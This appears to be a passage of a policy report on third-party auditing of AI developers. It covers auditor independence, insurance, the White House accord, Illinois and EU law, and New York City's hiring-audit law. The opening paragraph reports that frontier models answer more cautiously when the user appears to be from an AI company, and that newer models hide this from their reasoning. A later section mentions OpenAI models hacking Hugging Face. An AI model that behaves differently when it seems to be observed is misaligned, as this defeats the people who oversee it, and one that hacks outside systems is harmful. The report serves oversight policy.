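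Models may also behave differently for an auditor than for an ordinary user. In August 2026 the AI research group Transluce reported that frontier models change their answers depending on who the user appears to be, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, so the change is harder to spot. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample how models behave when nothing indicates that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors can combine sampling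 with testing in advance, much as the EPA used both road and laboratory tests after the Volkswagen case.

### Can auditors keep up?

Several critics doubt that better methods will be enough. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed audit system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's audit requirement for AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

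Brundage and colleagues' proposal answers part of this criticism. It covers misuse, accidents, theft and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, and it requires auditors to state what they left out. But it deliberately excludes wider effects, such as economic upheaval or people losing skills because they rely on AI. A developer could therefore get an excellent audit result while causing harms that many people care about more than the ones audited. That is acceptable if the report makes the exclusion obvious, but people easily overlook exclusions, as they did with TRUSTe's seal.

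Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, also worries about narrow scope. If an auditor agrees to examine only a few safeguards, customers may mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) wants auditors to disclose their business ties and submit to independent reviews of their work. Schellman sells such audits and would probably benefit from these rules, but her advice fits what went wrong at Enron and PIP.

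The developer also usually decides which outsiders get access. METR did test two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025 without the company's involvement, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* goes too far in saying that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they select. But METR's tests couldn't reveal how DeepSeek made decisions or guarded its systems, because an auditor needs the developer's permission to see that. The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, is cautious about inviting auditors. A 2025 report by the Forum describes outside assessments as something its members use "where appropriate".

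METR's main answer to doubts about its independence is that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models (*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). This removes the fee from G, an attester's gain from keeping quiet, but not the value of being invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, can't stop developers from using future access as leverage. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the same danger.

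METR's record with Anthropic is some evidence against this worry. METR published an unfavourable review in May, and by August its staff were working inside the company. But this is one evaluator and one developer, and nobody outside can know whether METR would have written something harsher if it hadn't needed Anthropic's cooperation.

Personal ties are harder to remove than fees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes evaluators that share donors and board members with one another and hire from the companies they assess. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the husband of a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials point out that the field is small, and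 that people who have worked at these companies are well placed to judge their models. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees advise on specific technical questions but don't lead the audit.

Working inside a company could give auditors new ties to it. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside the staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Lloyd's Register had the same fear about its surveyors and moved them between ports. AI auditors could rotate too, but learning how a frontier developer works takes much longer than learning a new port. Keeping auditors out isn't a good solution either. Chiodo shares Edwards's concern but thinks auditors need access to people above all, because being given a million documents is as useless to them as being given none.

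Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since it can't audit work that none of its members understand. Few organisations could assemble such a team. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists from other firms and automate as much as possible, though automation would help more with testing models than with judging managers. For now, evaluators can ask narrower questions. METR's two and a half people couldn't have audited all of Anthropic in eleven weeks, but they could study how fast its models were improving.

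## Who is creating demand for AI auditors

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Other AI companies increasingly have outside reasons to hire an auditor. Business customers want evidence before they buy, some insurers no longer want to cover AI automatically, and governments have started to request or require audits. In most cases, the audited company still picks its own auditor.

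| Source of demand | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | The seller | The seller | Customers may delay or cancel a purchase |
| Insurers | The insurer or the applicant | Usually the applicant, through a fee or the premium | A higher premium, narrower cover or no policy |
| White House accord | The developer | Normally the developer | A board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |
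| Illinois law | The developer | The developer | A published report with redactions, and a fine if the company broke the law |
| New York City hiring law | The employer or the tool's supplier | The employer or the supplier | A published summary, but no duty to stop using the tool |
| EU AI Act | Usually nobody, since most providers assess themselves | The provider | The provider must fix the system before selling it |

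### Customers who won't buy without a report

SOC 2, the security report that software companies show their customers, became common without a general law requiring it. In 1992 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, issued rules for reports on outside firms such as payroll processors, so that each client's auditor wouldn't have to visit them. When companies began storing data with cloud providers, they asked for these reports as proof of security, though the rules weren't meant for that. The AICPA responded in 2011 with SOC 2, which has criteria for security and optional ones for matters such as privacy.

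A bank that wants to use a small company's software asks for an audit report in its purchasing questionnaire. The seller knows that other banks will ask for one too, and it can give them all the same report.

A "Type 1" report covers whether the seller's controls were well designed on a particular date. For a "Type 2" report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year. If some didn't, she lists the exceptions, and the customer decides whether they matter. A bad finding therefore hurts the seller only if customers read the report. Many purchasing departments probably just check that a report exists, and if the allegations against Delve are true, its business depended on customers doing only that.

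SOC 2 was also designed for data security. An auditor might confirm that only authorised staff can open a law firm's contracts, while the AI system that summarises them keeps leaving out important clauses.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is more directly relevant. To be certified, a company must assess how its AI systems could harm people, decide who is responsible for each risk, and audit its own work. The certifier examines the company's documents and then its practices, returns every year, and repeats the full audit in the third year. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, which Avani Desai runs. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what certifiers need to know about AI, was not published until July 2025, so certifiers issued the earliest certificates under general rules for auditing management systems.

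Unlike the other two standards, AIUC-1 requires an auditor to attack the AI system to see what it does. Testers try to make an agent leak data or invent answers, for example. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and repeats the technical tests every quarter.

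Quarterly tests are better than yearly ones but may still be too infrequent. If each weekly change has a 10% chance of undermining a finding, the finding has a 25% chance of lasting a quarter and about a 0.4% chance of lasting a year.

### Insurers who want to leave AI out

Boiler insurers inspected boilers because they paid when one burst, but some insurers today would rather not cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

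Insurance exclusions create demand for auditors indirectly. A company whose ordinary policy no longer covers its chatbot has to bear the risk or buy separate cover, and the seller of that cover will want to know how often the chatbot is wrong. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has sold policies on the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through the Lloyd's insurance market in 2025. Both assess a system before covering it, partly because an insurer that pays out when a system gets worse needs a record of how well it performed at the start.

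Some insurers fund tests, but mainly to set their own prices, and they have little reason to share the results with competitors. There is no public evidence that insurers have jointly backed a laboratory, as American fire insurers did for William Merrill in the 1890s.

AI is harder to insure than wiring because the claims may arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and set its premium accordingly. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, it will have no claims in most years and 10,000 in a year when the model fails. The average is the same, but 10,000 claims at once could bankrupt the insurer. Because such failures are rare, it would also have very little evidence on whether audits help.

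The law is uncertain too. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Insurers might eventually learn to price such claims, but no ordinary policy could cover a catastrophe that cost more than the insurer's assets. Insurers are therefore more likely to pay for tests of customer-service agents than for a search for the worst dangers of frontier models.

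### The White House accord

The Hugging Face incident also led to the largest new commitment to audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes their own assessment. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems reported.

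The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" for the board committees to meet by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

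An audit needs criteria before it begins, but these deadlines require the companies to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for their controls. An auditor could spend January learning how the company works. If she helps write the controls instead, she will later be judging her own work, a conflict Desai warns about. The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

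Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody has announced a penalty for a company that breaks its promises. A White House official told Curi that the companies know the most about AI and need to agree among themselves on what they want. Some officials and executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the AI companies, which could create an opening for consultancies and defence contractors. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. American accounting firms tried something similar with peer review, and critics doubted the reviewers' independence even without a geopolitical rivalry.

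Two of the signatories had named outside evaluators before the deadline was set. Anthropic is working with METR, the consultancy Accenture, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture will test this rule, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's models. The partnership is a small part of Accenture's business, but that may not be enough to ensure independence, since Enron also provided only a small part of Arthur Andersen's fees.

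OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the assessors good choices but says the agreements fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord's vaguer promise has made it easier to leave Altman's stricter pledge unfulfilled.

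### Illinois and the other states

Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits of large AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the legislature passed the bill, SB 315, in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The governor signed it on 6 July. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but neither requires an independent audit. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it.

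The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, earn over $500 million a year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything she reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can make her read those documents on its premises and forbid her to take notes.

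These rules stop a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but it can still choose an auditor known for such reports or replace a strict one the following year. Factories in Gujarat had the same freedom before the experiment there took it away. The law also has no procedure for licensing auditors or inspecting their work.

The developer also has a lot of influence over the criteria. It has to publish a safety framework that covers topics listed in the law, such as how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, but it chooses the thresholds itself. The auditor then checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. A company with a vague framework will therefore find it easier to comply than one that makes precise promises.

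The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state's copy may also contain redactions.

A bad audit finding carries no penalty itself, but it may reveal a punishable violation. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework. Even a moderate audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale would cost at least as much as a first fine, so a company that cared only about money might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to commission a thorough audit. Bad publicity is probably a stronger threat. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm guide, also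 warns that audit findings could become evidence in lawsuits.

Other states are starting with the auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California enacted two measures this year. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for "independent verification organisations", which would check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an audit. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and testified at hearings on both measures.

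Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required a legislative commission to consider whether the state should have a framework for verification organisations and, if so, whether it could license them. The commission also had to consider whether risk levels can be measured. Its report was due on 1 November.

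Congress could replace some of these state rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, has a part on independent verification. Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of the state's if it required audits that were at least as strict. But Trump opposes such legislation, and Duball reports that the Speaker of the House has called agreement on it "elusive".

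### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act will create less work for outside auditors than its length suggests. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, need a conformity assessment before putting the CE mark on them, but most can do it themselves, as with many other products. The main exceptions are some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

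An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that July.

Frontier models come under separate European rules. The code of practice that many developers signed in 2025 commits them to outside evaluation of their riskiest models. A developer can skip this evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search fails to find a qualified evaluator, since there may not be enough of them.

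The EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, offers a stricter model for choosing auditors. In the year before the audit, an auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the result isn't wholly favourable, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. Cooley also cites Vietnam, where high-risk AI systems must undergo audits and independent tests before use and again after significant changes.

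The British government decided not to regulate AI auditors yet. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, it counted about 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, but judged that it was too early to accredit them because there were few settled standards to hold them to. It promised an £11 million fund for better methods and a group of experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a list of skills.

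### What New York City's audit law achieved

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, so there is already some evidence of the effects of a weakly enforced law. An employer that uses software to score or sort candidates must have an independent auditor calculate how often it selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.75. The law sets no passing ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software.

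The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software. An outsider can't tell whether each of the other employers broke the law, used no such software, or decided that its software didn't count. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

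The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The agency relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the right office.

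Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work, because bias in hiring is close to a pure credence quality. Rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, and they can't see how it scored anyone else. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, so many employers could reasonably have expected to save money by doing nothing.

Illinois avoids some of these faults. Its law covers only a handful of large companies, they must register with the state, and a missing report would be easy to notice. But its officials could be as passive as New York's about checking the quality of the reports.

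### Proposals for choosing and supervising the auditors

Several proposals would have someone other than the developer oversee AI auditors. In 2022 Deborah Raji and colleagues, who study AI and law, proposed a national board, modelled partly on the PCAOB, that would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them and monitor their work.

The PCAOB is the model with the best evidence behind it, but it spreads its costs over thousands of listed companies. If a small AI audit board cost $20 million a year and six developers shared the bill, each would pay about $3.3 million, perhaps as much as the audit itself. The developers could easily afford this. With so few audits, the board could also inspect every one, so nobody would gain from stealing its inspection list, as KPMG's staff stole the PCAOB's.

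Licensed verifiers would have more power. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested in 2019 that governments should set safety goals and license private organisations to work out how companies can meet them. Each developer would have to hire one of these organisations, and competition between them might lead to better methods. However, New York's garages were also licensed, and those with more competitors passed more cars. The result would depend on whether the government checked the verifiers' work and took licences away from lenient ones.

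The Federation of American Scientists wants an independent clearinghouse for AI evaluation. A clearinghouse could collect a levy from developers and assign auditors to them at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would address the conflict of interest that Illinois leaves in place. But random assignment helps less when only three or four organisations can do the work, because a developer will know all of them and may have employed some of their staff.

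These proposals address different weaknesses, so a government could combine them, with a clearinghouse to choose the auditors and a board to inspect their work. Changing who chooses the auditors is probably the more urgent reform for AI, because inspectors need agreed criteria for good work and these hardly exist yet. Developers would resist sharing their most valuable secrets with an auditor they didn't choose, so a clearinghouse would at least have to let them object to an auditor with ties to a competitor.

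### Would AI be safer without private auditors?

Some critics think audits will mainly protect the companies. A developer could answer calls for regulation by pointing to its auditor and to the accord's White House ceremony. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, told Curi that disclosures based only on companies' goodwill aren't enough.

This worry is justified when the auditor's report stays secret or covers only what the company wants to show, but less so when the findings become public. METR's reviews have embarrassed Anthropic at least mildly and given critics facts they wouldn't otherwise have had. Audits also needn't replace regulation, since a government that wants to regulate AI developers needs somebody to tell it what those developers are doing.

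A related objection is to giving certified developers legal protection. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given them a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of losing a $10 billion lawsuit, and a certificate would halve the amount it had to pay. The certificate would save it an average of $50 million a year, many times the price of an audit. Developers would look for the verifier most likely to certify them, and injured people would find it harder to get compensation.

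Supporters of legal protection can reasonably reply that if every finding can become evidence in court, companies have a reason to write less down and show auditors as little as they can. Cooley already advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers out of court. A narrower protection might cover faults that the company reported to its auditor and promptly fixed, and lapse if the company had hidden anything. That would reward openness without making the certificate so valuable. Illinois offers no protection of this kind, which seems the safer choice while nobody knows how good the audits are.

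The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Many of Britain's 524 firms could check a company's paperwork, but few could search a frontier model for hidden abilities. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI. If other developers also turn to METR, a single blind spot in its work could affect most of the industry.

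Demand for AI auditors can create a supply of them, given time. Illinois left almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first compulsory audits, which is long enough to train some people but hardly enough for them to gain much experience. The six companies that signed the accord had about three months. Congress's first steamboat law is a warning against requiring inspections before there are criteria for them. Until there are more experts, narrow audits that state their limits are better than broad audits by people who lack the skills to do them.

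Direct government testing would avoid most of these problems. Government scientists don't depend on fees from developers, and some have secret knowledge about weapons that no private auditor should have. The American government already does some testing. In an executive order signed on 2 June, Trump asked developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

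But participation is voluntary, and the public learns little from it. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, a coalition complained that the framework for these reviews was still confidential and urged Trump to release it. A test whose criteria and results stay secret may help the government, but a hospital choosing an AI system can't rely on it. A month of access to a finished model also doesn't show how the company uses more powerful models internally. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to study even part of that use.

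Government testers also have conflicts of interest. An administration that wants its country's companies to win an international race may not want to announce that their best model is unsafe, and a new president can replace the people in charge, as recently happened at the PCAOB. Governments are the natural choice for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but a private auditor is more likely to be believed about whether a company keeps its promises, if the company didn't choose her and she can publish what she finds.
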